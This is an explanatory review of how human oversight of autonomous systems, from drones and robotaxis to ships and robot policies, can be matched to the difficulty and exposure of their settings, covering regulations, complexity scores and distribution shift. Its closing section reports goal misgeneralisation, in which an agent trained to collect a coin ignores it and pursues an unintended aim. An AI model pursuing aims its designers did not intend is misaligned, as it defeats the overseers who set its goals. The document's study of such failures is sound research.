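# Matching human oversight of autonomous systems to the difficulty of their surroundings

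## What does it mean to fit oversight to a setting?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act for long stretches without a person steering them, such as self-driving cars, drones, crewless ships and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). Oversight includes all the ways people check and correct such a system: evidence required before its release, limits on where it runs, live supervision, the power to step in, and review afterwards. The setting is whatever surrounds the system while it acts, from a shipping lane to a company's computer network. Settings differ greatly in how hard they are for a machine to handle and how much harm a failure could do, so regulators and operators have to decide how far oversight should differ too.

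A drone three metres across might fly over open sea one day and over a city centre the next, with the same hardware and software. If a motor failed, the drone would most likely hit water at sea, but over the city it could hit a pedestrian. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out a fairly detailed method for deciding what should differ between the two flights, called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). SORA covers flights that fall between the lightly regulated "open" category and full aircraft certification. Its safety target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, wherever the drone flies.

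The proof an operator must provide changes with the setting. EASA sorts flights into ground risk classes from 1 to 10, according to the drone's size and speed and the number of people per square kilometre below it. A three-metre drone that flies no faster than 35 metres per second falls into class 3 where there are fewer than five people per square kilometre, and into class 7 over the downtown of most cities. The guidance lists forests and deserts as examples of the less populated areas, which presumably include most open sea too. Operators face heavier demands in higher classes. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator declares that it meets a requirement. At the middle level, it normally has to submit its evidence, and at the highest, the authority or a body it designates verifies that the requirement is met.

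A fixed target takes more evidence to support in some settings than in others. Deaths per flight hour equal the rate at which operators lose control of the drone, multiplied by the average number of deaths per loss of control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loss of control kills 0.0001 people on average over the sea and 0.1 over the city. To stay at one death per million hours, the sea operator can lose control no more than once in 100 hours, and the city operator no more than once in 100,000. About 300 hours of flying without a loss of control would support the sea figure at 95 per cent confidence. The city figure would take about 300,000 hours, which few operators could fly as a test, so the authority also has to look at design, training and maintenance.

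### The parts of oversight

Besides the evidence required before release, a regulator could vary where and when the drone may fly, how many drones one person looks after, how fast that person must be able to step in, who may overrule whom, and what investigators review afterwards. These are separate choices. A drone with very little evidence behind it might fly safely enough in a closed area with a pilot at the controls, but the same pilot would be of little use if the radio link took ten seconds to respond.

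California adopted rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026 that address most of these parts separately. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives the main figures. Before release, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 at each stage for heavy vehicles. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. After release, the department can restrict where, how fast and in what weather the vehicles drive, and limit the size of the fleet. Companies have 30 seconds to answer a call from police or fire crews, and two minutes to direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone. They must also report system failures,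 immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and police can issue the manufacturer a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law.

A cap on fleet size does not determine how many vehicles each supervisor handles, so a small fleet with one overstretched supervisor can be worse off than a large, well-staffed one. The number of machines that one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025), a review of 22 research projects, describes the maritime sector, where operators who now watch several automated ships from a distance may lose their skills, lose track of the situation or face more information than they can absorb.

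Regulations have their own terms for who may overrule whom. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives information, advice or a new goal to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, from a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. California also gives local emergency officials authority over whole fleets, since a company may not keep its cars in a zone those officials have closed. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces part of the EU AI Act, requires that human supervisors of high-risk AI systems be able, as appropriate, to decline to use the system, reverse its output, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

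### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of live supervision usually focus on a person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act on its own and can interrupt it or take over. When everyone is out of the loop, the system runs without live supervision.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match these arrangements to jobs in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would have a person approve the steps that restore service after a failure, because errors there can do major damage. They would have a person watch predictive maintenance and steady operation. They would let the machine balance electrical load within preset safety limits, because this happens in milliseconds and no human could react in time. They add a human in command, who sets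 goals and limits and matters most in a crisis. They stress that a person who approves takes part in the decision, whereas a person who watches can only override a decision the system makes by itself.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates human approval as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Approval also depends on how much the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a software agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in a single command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. People who monitor a reliable system instead of approving its actions lose attention over long periods, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), and fast systems act before people can react.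 Watching a dependable drone over an empty sea is therefore close to the worst assignment for a person, because nothing happens for hours.

A system that runs without live supervision still needs the other parts of oversight. EASA accepts that a highly automated drone may fly without a remote pilot being able to intervene, but its operator still needs authorisation and evidence. The terms used to describe oversight also need defining. *Principles into Practice* objects that many people who talk about humans "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. A pilot who approves each flight plan and then only monitors the flight is in the loop for planning and on the loop for flying.

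### Complexity and exposure

Calling a setting "dangerous" conflates its environmental complexity with its exposure. Environmental complexity is how hard the setting is for the system to handle because of clutter, unpredictability, unfamiliarity and little time to react. Exposure is how many people, and how much else of value, a failure there could harm.

An empty mine can have high complexity and very little exposure. One of the projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed tested teams of inspection drones in a laboratory and then in Boulby Mine, in the north of England. Underground tunnels have clutter, poor visibility, patchy communications and no GPS, all of which Sharma and Pursiainen list as hard for robots. But with no miners nearby, the loss from a crash would mostly be a drone. A quiet street beside a school can have low complexity and high exposure. It may be straight, slow and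 nearly free of traffic, and a self-driving car could drive it well a thousand times, but a single failure as the children come out could kill one of them.

California's rules for autonomous heavy trucks include a real case of this kind. The trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach the area in which they normally operate. The California DMV says its related rule on direct routes is meant to avoid needless detours through sensitive places such as residential areas. A slow residential street is not the most demanding road for a truck's software, so the concern seems to be exposure.

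Exposure and difficulty often rise together, because people are a source of clutter and surprise. Distinguishing them is still useful, since different measures reduce them. Clearing a street lowers exposure but doesn't improve the software, and fitting a better camera doesn't reduce the number of people nearby. The European ground risk class is almost entirely a measure of exposure. It is based on the number of people below and the size and speed of the drone, while other parts of the assessment cover gusts, fog and radio masts.

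### Declared, handled and recognised conditions

How well a system copes with complexity depends on three sets of conditions that are easy to confuse. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that the maker declares the system fit for, such as certain roads in daylight and dry weather. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker to state this domain and certify that the vehicle's design prevents it from driving itself outside it. The safe envelope is the set of conditions in which the system performs acceptably, whatever its maker has declared. The third is the set of conditions that the system's runtime monitors can recognise. These components watch the running system and signal when conditions or outputs look unsafe.

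In practice, the three don't match in several ways. If they did, oversight would be far simpler, because the car would handle everything inside its domain and its monitors would signal exactly when it reached the edge.

A system may run in conditions that it cannot handle. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers crashes of Tesla cars that were using the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. The software relies on cameras alone, and its performance drops significantly in glare or when dust or other airborne matter obscures the view. Drivers could still use it in those conditions, so its use was permitted where it was not safe. In a group of crashes revealed by Tesla's own responses, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

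The same crashes show a gap between what a system can handle and what its monitors recognise. Tesla had installed a component to detect degraded camera vision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A monitor's failure to signal a problem is called a miss. Tesla's analysis was that a later update to the component might have affected three of the nine incidents that NHTSA had identified. These are an investigation's concerns, not its final findings, and NHTSA was still seeking information from Tesla in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

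A monitor can also raise a false alarm, signaling a problem when there is none. In December 2025 a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars also sent requests to people for confirmation, and the requests piled up until late replies added to the congestion. A request was a false alarm if the car could have crossed safely without help, but Waymo doesn't report how many of these there were. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently not a failure of the cars' software. If he is right, the weak point was how the company supervised so many cars at once.

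The remaining, less dramatic mismatch occurs when a system can handle conditions outside its declared domain. When police close a motorway and send a self-driving truck down another road, the truck might manage the detour even though its maker never declared it fit for that road. The California DMV notes that such a truck may have to move to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash, but a vehicle that stops in the wrong place can still block an ambulance.

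### Variable oversight and a fixed standard

The case for variable oversight starts from the scarcity of human attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every step once software agents take long chains of actions. It proposes placing human decisions at chosen points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. The EU AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, also calls for oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) would keep people in the loop at first and gradually withdraw them as confidence grows. On this view, a rule strict enough for the city centre would waste effort over the sea and train supervisors to approve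 actions without checking them, and a milder rule suited to the sea would leave the city unprotected. Variable oversight assigns inspectors, test hours and alert supervisors to the places where a failure would do the most harm.

One argument for a fixed standard is that assessors may not be able to grade settings well enough, and a fixed minimum protects people even when a grade is wrong. A grade reflects what the assessor expected, and Sharma and Pursiainen stress that crises bring events beyond what designers modelled. A stretch of sea graded as empty may have a regatta on it. The company that knows the system best also gains most from a lenient grade, and a uniform rule gives it less to argue about. Some duties also do not depend on how capable a machine is. In a defence case described in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, national law demands human responsibility for lethal decisions,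 which rules out mere supervision from on the loop. The EU AI Act sets a similar minimum for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act permits exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

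## What makes one setting harder than another?

A rule that varies oversight with the setting needs a way to grade how difficult settings are. Researchers have tried to measure environmental complexity for military robots and, more recently, for self-driving cars. Air traffic researchers worked on a similar problem even earlier, to predict when a controller would have too much to do. A regulator could base a rule on such a measure only if it predicted failures or workload fairly well, including for systems and places not used to tune it.

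### Scoring a robot's surroundings

In 2003 a working group of US government agencies and contractors began developing the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe its three scores: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and the machine's independence from people. Independence alone would be a poor measure of autonomy, because a washing machine needs no help during a wash cycle, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous.

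The environmental factors include terrain, weather, light, radio interference, buildings, wildlife, chemical and other hazards, and the size, density and intent of nearby objects. Surroundings count as harder if they change quickly and easier if aids such as GPS are available. The group proposed a more general measure, the solution ratio, which is the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task. In the middle of a flat, open field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. It rises as fewer moves work and becomes infinite when none do. But a wide bridge and a narrow one can have the same ratio, so the group added a level of difficulty that depends on how much clearance the robot has.

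An assessor rates each small task on each metric, often from 0 to 10, then multiplies each score by the metric's weight and averages the results. In one example, a task scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Because this method divides by the number of metrics instead of the total weight, two scores of 10 would average 11. Dividing by the total weight, as in a standard weighted average, would give the example task 7.1.

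The arithmetic is easy to repair, but the group had also not agreed on any weights, so until it had guidelines, a metric could only count fully or not at all. Several environmental scales were still "to be defined", and the group judged that a single overall index would probably be too simple. According to NIST, the US standards institute that sponsored the work, it moved to a committee of the engineering standards body SAE in January 2008. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on crewless ships, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) doubt that numeric scales can easily capture the conditions in which autonomy is safe. In its 2007 form, ALFUS is a useful checklist, but two assessors could grade the same valley quite differently.

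### Dynamic density in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers each handle a block of airspace called a sector. In the 1990s the usual measures of their workload only counted the aircraft in it. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, a NASA report, added eight factors that came out of interviews with controllers. Three of them count the aircraft that changed heading, speed or altitude within two minutes. Two count aircraft with a close neighbour, either within five nautical miles or between five and ten. The other three count aircraft on course for a conflict with another, at three ranges of distance. The measure is a simple sum:

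dynamic density = number of aircraft + (weight × factor), added up over the eight factors

To test dynamic density, observers sat behind controllers at four high-altitude sectors of the Denver control centre for 24.5 hours and counted visible actions such as radio calls and adjustments to the radar display. With every weight set to 1, dynamic density explained 55 per cent of the variation in controllers' activity, while the aircraft count alone explained 33 per cent.

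Laudeman and colleagues then used half of the data to find the weights that best fitted the controllers' activity. Each aircraft in the sector added 0.79 to the score, and each turning aircraft added another 2.17. Ten aircraft flying straight and well apart score 7.9. If four of them turn, the sector's score rises to 16.6, higher than the 15.8 for a sector with twenty aircraft flying straight and well apart, even though it has half as many aircraft.

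On the other half of the data, the fitted weights gave a correlation of 0.71 with activity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Equal weights gave 0.67, slightly better than the 0.65 from weights based on a survey of 65 controllers. The controllers had given by far the most weight to predicted conflicts between aircraft less than 25 nautical miles apart. The fitted weights gave these conflicts almost none, possibly because they are rare. The controllers may still have been right, because the observers could count only what they saw, and someone watching two converging aircraft may be working very hard without touching a key.

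A supervisor who plans staffing also needs to know the complexity in advance. Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke, at the research organisation MITRE, cut the candidate metrics to 12, partly according to how well each could be forecast up to two hours ahead. Laudeman and colleagues left open whether fitted weights carry over to other airspace. In the experiment reported in *Cross-sector transferability of metrics for air traffic controller workload* (2016), a metric with no tuned weights gave the best predictions across sectors and groups of controllers. It was based on the "solution space", roughly the safe manoeuvres still available, and is similar in concept to the ALFUS solution ratio.

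Dynamic density has better evidence than any other measure in this section, but it measures how busy a trained person is in one kind of airspace. A supervisor's workload can be low while the machine is having difficulty with its task.

### Scoring traffic scenes

For driving, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Quantification of Driving Scenarios with Dynamic Evolution Characteristics*, score a single moment on the road as follows:

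complexity = (C₁ + C₂) × C₃

C₁ covers weather, light and time of day, and C₂ covers obstacles and slippery surfaces. C₃ is the car's speed multiplied by a sum over the other road users. Each road user adds more to the sum when close by or partly hidden.

The multiplication has some odd consequences. On a clear day and a dry road with no obstacles, C₁ and C₂ are both zero, so the score is zero even if the car is driving through a crowd. A stationary car also scores zero, because its speed is zero.

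That second result fits badly with newer evidence. *Commit2Drive* (2026) uses fixed rules to sort moments of simulated driving into simple and complex. A moment is complex if, for example, a pedestrian is within 20 metres or a vehicle is less than three seconds from a collision. The paper tested two models that state a driving decision in words and also plan a path. Between simple and complex moments, the mismatch between the stated decision and the actual driving rose from 13.2 to 63.3 per cent for one model and from 9.1 to 69.1 per cent for the other. The mismatch was worst when the car was stopped or moving slowly, for instance near a red light or behind a blocked lane, and these moments also had the highest rate of driving infractions.

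Liu and colleagues also have a second version of their score, which adds how much conditions change over a minute. The highest-scoring fifth of the recordings comes mostly from motorways under the single-moment version, because of their speed, and mostly from city streets under the second version. When the researchers sorted 519 one-minute recordings into four groups by the second version, an object detector was generally less accurate in the more complex groups. The two middle groups were close together, so the score tracks difficulty for that detector at least coarsely.

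Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested an adapted version against a planner, the software that chooses a car's path. They combined complexity with coverage, meaning how often similar scenes appear in the planner's training data:

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage reaches its maximum of 1 once the data contain a chosen number of similar scenes. A scene with complexity 0.4 that appears half as often as required gets a competence score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The researchers trained a planner on driving in Singapore and ran it on driving in Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10. Squaring them shows that the score accounts for roughly one per cent of the variation in error, which is far too little to decide whether a car needs a supervisor at a given moment.

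Human ratings don't provide a firm scale either. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) tested 29 people in a simulator at three levels of complexity. They rated the upper two levels harder to drive safely than the lowest, but did not rate those two differently. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) treats city roads as the complex setting in one experiment and the simple setting in the other, because rural speeds were higher in the second case. *DEV* (2025) points out that a group of pedestrians chatting on the pavement may matter less than one person walking towards a crossing, and says that how to calculate an index that is meaningful for risk is an open question.

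The closest thing to a rule is a scheme for grading test roads in Beijing's automated driving zone from 1 to 5, which Yue, Jia and Li (2026) present in *Autonomous Driving Open Road Complexity Classification*. Their score combines the layout of the road, its traffic, and its record of violations, conflicts and disruptions. Ten experts compared these indicators in pairs to produce the weights. Grades can differ along a single street. One section of Liangshuihe Second Street scores 0.62 (level 4) and another scores 0.53 (level 3). Yue and colleagues propose starting new vehicles on levels 1 and 2 and opening levels 4 and 5 only to vehicles that have passed a harder assessment. Some level 5 roads could be closed to testing entirely.

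Their evidence is weak for a rule with those consequences. They report that the grades agreed with the views of experienced practitioners, and that roads in levels 4 and 5 generally had more recorded incidents, but they give no statistics. The incident comparison is also partly circular, because conflicts and disruptions are already used to calculate the grade. The weights come from expert judgement, which did worse than equal weights in the air traffic study.

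### A worked example

A small calculation with invented scores shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an assessor scores a crewless ship approaching a harbour and a self-driving car on a suburban street from 0 to 10 on four factors, where 10 is hardest. The harbour has buoys, moored boats and ferries, and the ship's software has mostly dealt with open water, but its sensors can pick up most hazards minutes ahead. The street is tidy and familiar to the car, but a child can run out from behind a parked van.

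| | Harbour approach | Suburban street |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 7 | 4 |
| Unpredictability | 5 | 6 |
| Unfamiliarity | 8 | 2 |
| Lack of time to react | 3 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Average with 40% on time, 20% on each other factor | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The harbour is harder than the street when all four factors have equal weight, but the street becomes harder when time to react reaches about 31 per cent of the total and the other three factors share the rest equally. The settings themselves don't determine whether the right weight for time is 25 or 40 per cent. An operator deciding how closely to watch would probably care most about time, while a developer deciding what data to collect would care more about unfamiliarity.

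Averaging can also hide a severe problem behind several mild ones. Huang and colleagues noted that a weighted minimum or maximum may sometimes work better than an average. If the assessor takes only the worst factor, the street scores 9 and the harbour 8.

Even the individual scores depend on who is supervising. Rødseth and Wennersberg compare how far ahead a ship's automation can reliably predict trouble with how long its operator needs to take over. They estimate that an operator in a control room needs less than a minute, but suggest 20 minutes for a crew asleep on board. The harbour's score of 3 for time would be much too low for the sleeping crew.

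### Hard for which system?

The main difficulty is that complexity depends on the system. Fog scatters visible light and can nearly blind a camera, but it affects radar much less. Liu and colleagues' scale still gives dense fog the maximum weather score of 1, whatever sensors the car has. Huang and colleagues saw the same problem with robot size. A large robot crosses a ditch more easily than a small one, but the small one may fit across a narrow bridge that the large one can't. Even their solution ratio, which they present as independent of the system, depends on which moves the robot can make.

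For software that learns from examples, a setting's difficulty also depends on those examples. In the data that Braat and colleagues used, the car is on a roundabout in 287 Singapore scenes but only 50 Boston scenes. A planner trained in Boston would therefore have a lower coverage score for the same roundabout than one trained in Singapore. Software that describes settings can also lack a pattern for one that people find simple. Thousands of scenes matched none of the nine patterns in Braat and colleagues' measure, including one in what looks like a car park.

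Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested whether Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia driving model, is more fragile in complex scenes. They ranked seven kinds of driving scene by how many road users and possible decisions they involve and how much precision they require, then added noise to the model's camera images. At intersections, ranked most complex, the model stayed within the error limit even at the highest noise level tested, 70 on the researchers' scale. In plain lane keeping, ranked simplest, it did so only up to 50. A likely reason is that traffic lights and crossing cars stand out even in a noisy picture, while keeping to a lane depends on fainter cues.

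When noise changed the model's explanation of its driving, however, 8.8 per cent of the resulting path changes at intersections were in the two most severe bands, against 2.9 per cent in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that engineers cannot use scene complexity "as a proxy for risk". The result comes from one model and one dataset, severity means distance from the original path and not crashes, and the intersections' greater tolerance was not statistically firm. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a lower complexity grade means a more robust system.

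Difficulty depends only partly on the system. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares different families of driving planners on 44 types of scenario, with five routes for each. Most do well at motorway cut-ins and merging into slow traffic, but do badly at accident scenes, roadworks, junctions without signals and giving way to emergency vehicles. The planners all drive in the same kind of test, so this pattern may not hold for a system with other sensors or another job. Within one class of vehicle, it could justify a list of scenarios that every company has to test. The amount of supervision would then depend on how often and how badly each system fails in those scenarios, which a score for the road alone does not measure.

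## Why do learned systems get worse when the setting changes?

Most of the systems discussed so far contain software that learned its task from examples, and such software usually works best in settings that resemble those examples. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. A self-driving car can fail even on a quiet, well-marked road if the road differs from the training roads in a way its software can't handle.

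### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what the system receives, such as a camera image, and y the right answer, such as "pedestrian" or "brake". The training examples come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each input and answer occur together. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, defines three kinds of shift according to which of three probabilities changes. P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer given input x.

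In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. A car trained mostly by day and then used at night receives many more dark images, but the correct label for a dark image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a ship's software must decide whether a small radar echo is a fishing boat or a buoy, and that 60 per cent of boats and 20 per cent of buoys give a flickering echo. In the training waters, 10 objects in 100 are boats, so 6 boats and 18 buoys flicker, and "buoy" is the right guess for a flickering echo three times out of four. On a fishing ground where 50 objects in 100 are boats, 30 boats and 10 buoys flicker, so the same guess is wrong three times out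 of four, even though boats and buoys each flicker as often as before.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so the correct answer for a familiar input changes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on data from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and ran them in Boston. In one nine-second test, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what the model was trained to learn.

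Real moves rarely fit one definition, since Boston also looks different from Singapore. Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what information the system receives. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that receives only the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic patterns change, a familiar count can be followed by very different traffic a minute later. If the controller had more information about where the vehicles were heading, it might not face a concept shift.

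### One model with two error rates

A system's error rate can rise even if every condition it meets is familiar. Suppose a detector is right 98 per cent of the time in clear daylight and 80 per cent of the time in night rain. If r is the share of driving that happens in night rain, then

error rate = 2% × (1 − r) + 20% × r

With 5 per cent night rain, the error rate is 1.9 + 1.0 = 2.9 per cent. With 40 per cent it is 1.2 + 8.0 = 9.2 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the model is as good in each condition as it was before. A maker that advertises 97.1 per cent accuracy based on the first place would be telling the truth, but a regulator in the second place would need the separate figures for each condition and the local weather records. If nobody had tested the detector in snow, those figures and records would not show how well it works there.

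Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them in other conditions. They used a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without false detections. Compared with clear daylight, scores fell by 50 to 63 per cent at night, 19 to 35 per cent in rain and 16 to 24 per cent in snow. The detector that scored highest in daylight fell from 0.68 to 0.32 at night.

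Fog lowered the detectors' scores by at most 3 per cent, which is surprisingly little for software that relies on camera images. But the bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so the weather was not the only difference. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, probably because the fog images contained only 23 buses. Scores for cars fell by 22 to 34 per cent at night, and this drop is more convincing because the night images contained 2,000 cars.

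### Incidental cues and new combinations

Training favours any rule that fits the examples, including rules that rely on details that happened to be present. If every demonstration of picking up a cup takes place on the same bare table, the look of the table predicts the right movement about as well as the cup does. Training won't favour a rule based on the cup over one based on the table until somebody changes the table.

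In *More Than Picturing the Future* (2026), researchers tested π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy (the trained software that turns what a robot senses into movements), on four tabletop tasks with a real robot. It succeeded in 69 of 120 trials in the training scene, but in only 2 of 120 after the researchers laid coloured paper over the workspace. They also examined the internal representations of another policy, LaST0, in simulated tasks whose scenery had visibly changed. The representations matched the correct task in only 2 per cent of images, since the policy had mostly learned to recognise the scene. The researchers' own training method raised that figure to 66 per cent, but on the real robot their policy's success rate still fell from 90.8 per cent to 37.5 per cent when they added the coloured paper.

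Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations cause a related problem. Suppose snow, roundabouts and police officers directing traffic each appear independently in 1 per cent of driving scenes. A million training scenes would contain about 10,000 examples of each, but only about one scene with all three. A person who knew how to handle each one could probably work out what to do. A model might instead have learned separate responses to the common combinations, and these may not help with the rare one.

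*More Than Picturing the Future* includes results from a simulated benchmark that tests this in a simple form, by swapping the starting positions of familiar objects. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar set-up | Reworded instruction | Swapped positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
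| LaST0 | 98.4 | 87.2 | 10.8 | 32.8 |
| The paper's own method | 99.2 | 89.2 | 18.2 | 36.4 |

The first three policies score highly when their instructions are reworded but almost never succeed when the task itself changes. A policy that ignored its instructions and repeated a memorised movement would produce the same pattern, so the high scores don't establish that these policies understand language.

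### How much is lost in a new city?

Image recognition systems have long shown drops like these. Existing models did worse on ImageNet-V2, a set of test photographs that researchers collected in 2019 by nearly the same method as the original ImageNet set. WILDS, from 2021, gathered datasets with real-world shifts, such as images from new hospitals. Preston and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which a skin-lesion classifier beat clinicians on images like its training data but did significantly worse on other images.

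*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a driving model trained only in Boston. Its path error averaged 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in the Singapore districts. Letting the model adjust itself as it drove removed only 10 to 36 per cent of the extra path error.

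This comparison doesn't show whether Singapore is simply harder to drive in. Wang and colleagues controlled for this better by testing two policies on the same Singapore scenarios. The policy trained in Boston succeeded in 42 per cent of them, and the one trained on the same amount of Singapore data succeeded in 55 per cent. The move therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and most of the failures would have happened anyway with so little training data. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap when moving from Singapore to Boston. An object detector trained only on Singapore scored 10.2 in Boston, against 16.5 for one trained on both cities. For dividing the scene into labelled areas, the scores were 43 and 76. But the models trained on both cities had more than twice as much data, so the gap overstates the effect of the move.

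A lower success rate doesn't always mean more dangerous failures. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three methods trained in one simulated town had average success rates of 5.8 to 14.3 per cent in four others. The least successful method collided at an average of 4.9 kilometres per hour, compared with about 11 for the other two.

### Where varied training has narrowed the gap

Training on more varied settings can close much of the gap, sometimes nearly all of it. In *TerraZero*, a paper from the company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator that kept changing the traffic, the hazards, and the size and handling of the vehicles. One policy was trained only on US maps, with no left-hand traffic. In Singapore it scored 0.747 on a measure of how closely simulated vehicles behave like recorded human drivers, where 1 is best. A policy whose training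 included Singapore scored 0.748.

Wang and colleagues found less transfer. Extra practice in a simulated Boston helped only modestly in Singapore, whereas practice on Singapore's map cut the failure rate there from 57.7 to 7.7 per cent. The greater variety in Wu and colleagues' simulator may explain the difference, although the two papers emphasise different measures. Both teams also gave the policy exact positions of lanes and vehicles instead of camera images, so neither result applies to the losses that Mahin and colleagues measured at night and in rain.

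Robots show a similar benefit from variety. *π0.5* (2025) reports that its robot policy generally performed better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. At 104, it did about as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves. The same policy later failed in the coloured paper test, but researchers had first adapted it to each task with roughly 60 to 90 demonstrations from a single scene, which may have undone much of the benefit. A buyer who tunes a robot in one room could also undo the benefit without noticing.

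The newest general-purpose AI models cope with change much better. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a paper from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let such models control robot arms directly, without any demonstrations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials, compared with 30 for π0.5. The comparison somewhat favours the general model, which could recover from controller errors that ended the other policies' trials. But it also revised its plan as it went, and could work out from the robot's movements that a camera was miscalibrated and correct for it. It was slow, however. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of them reasoning.

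Results from a wider range of places are less impressive. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 head-to-head comparisons at 124 real sites, including homes, factories and food courts. General models rivalled specialised robot policies, but none of the systems completed tasks reliably. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies for humanoid robots in simulated homes and offices. Success dropped sharply on new tasks and in new rooms, but the policies' ranking stayed much the same. Tests in familiar rooms can therefore help a buyer choose between two robots, but they do not show how well either will work elsewhere.

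### Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim

Goal misgeneralisation can be harder to notice than a robot knocking over a cup, because the system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an aim its designers didn't intend. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected a coin. During training the coin usually lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end.

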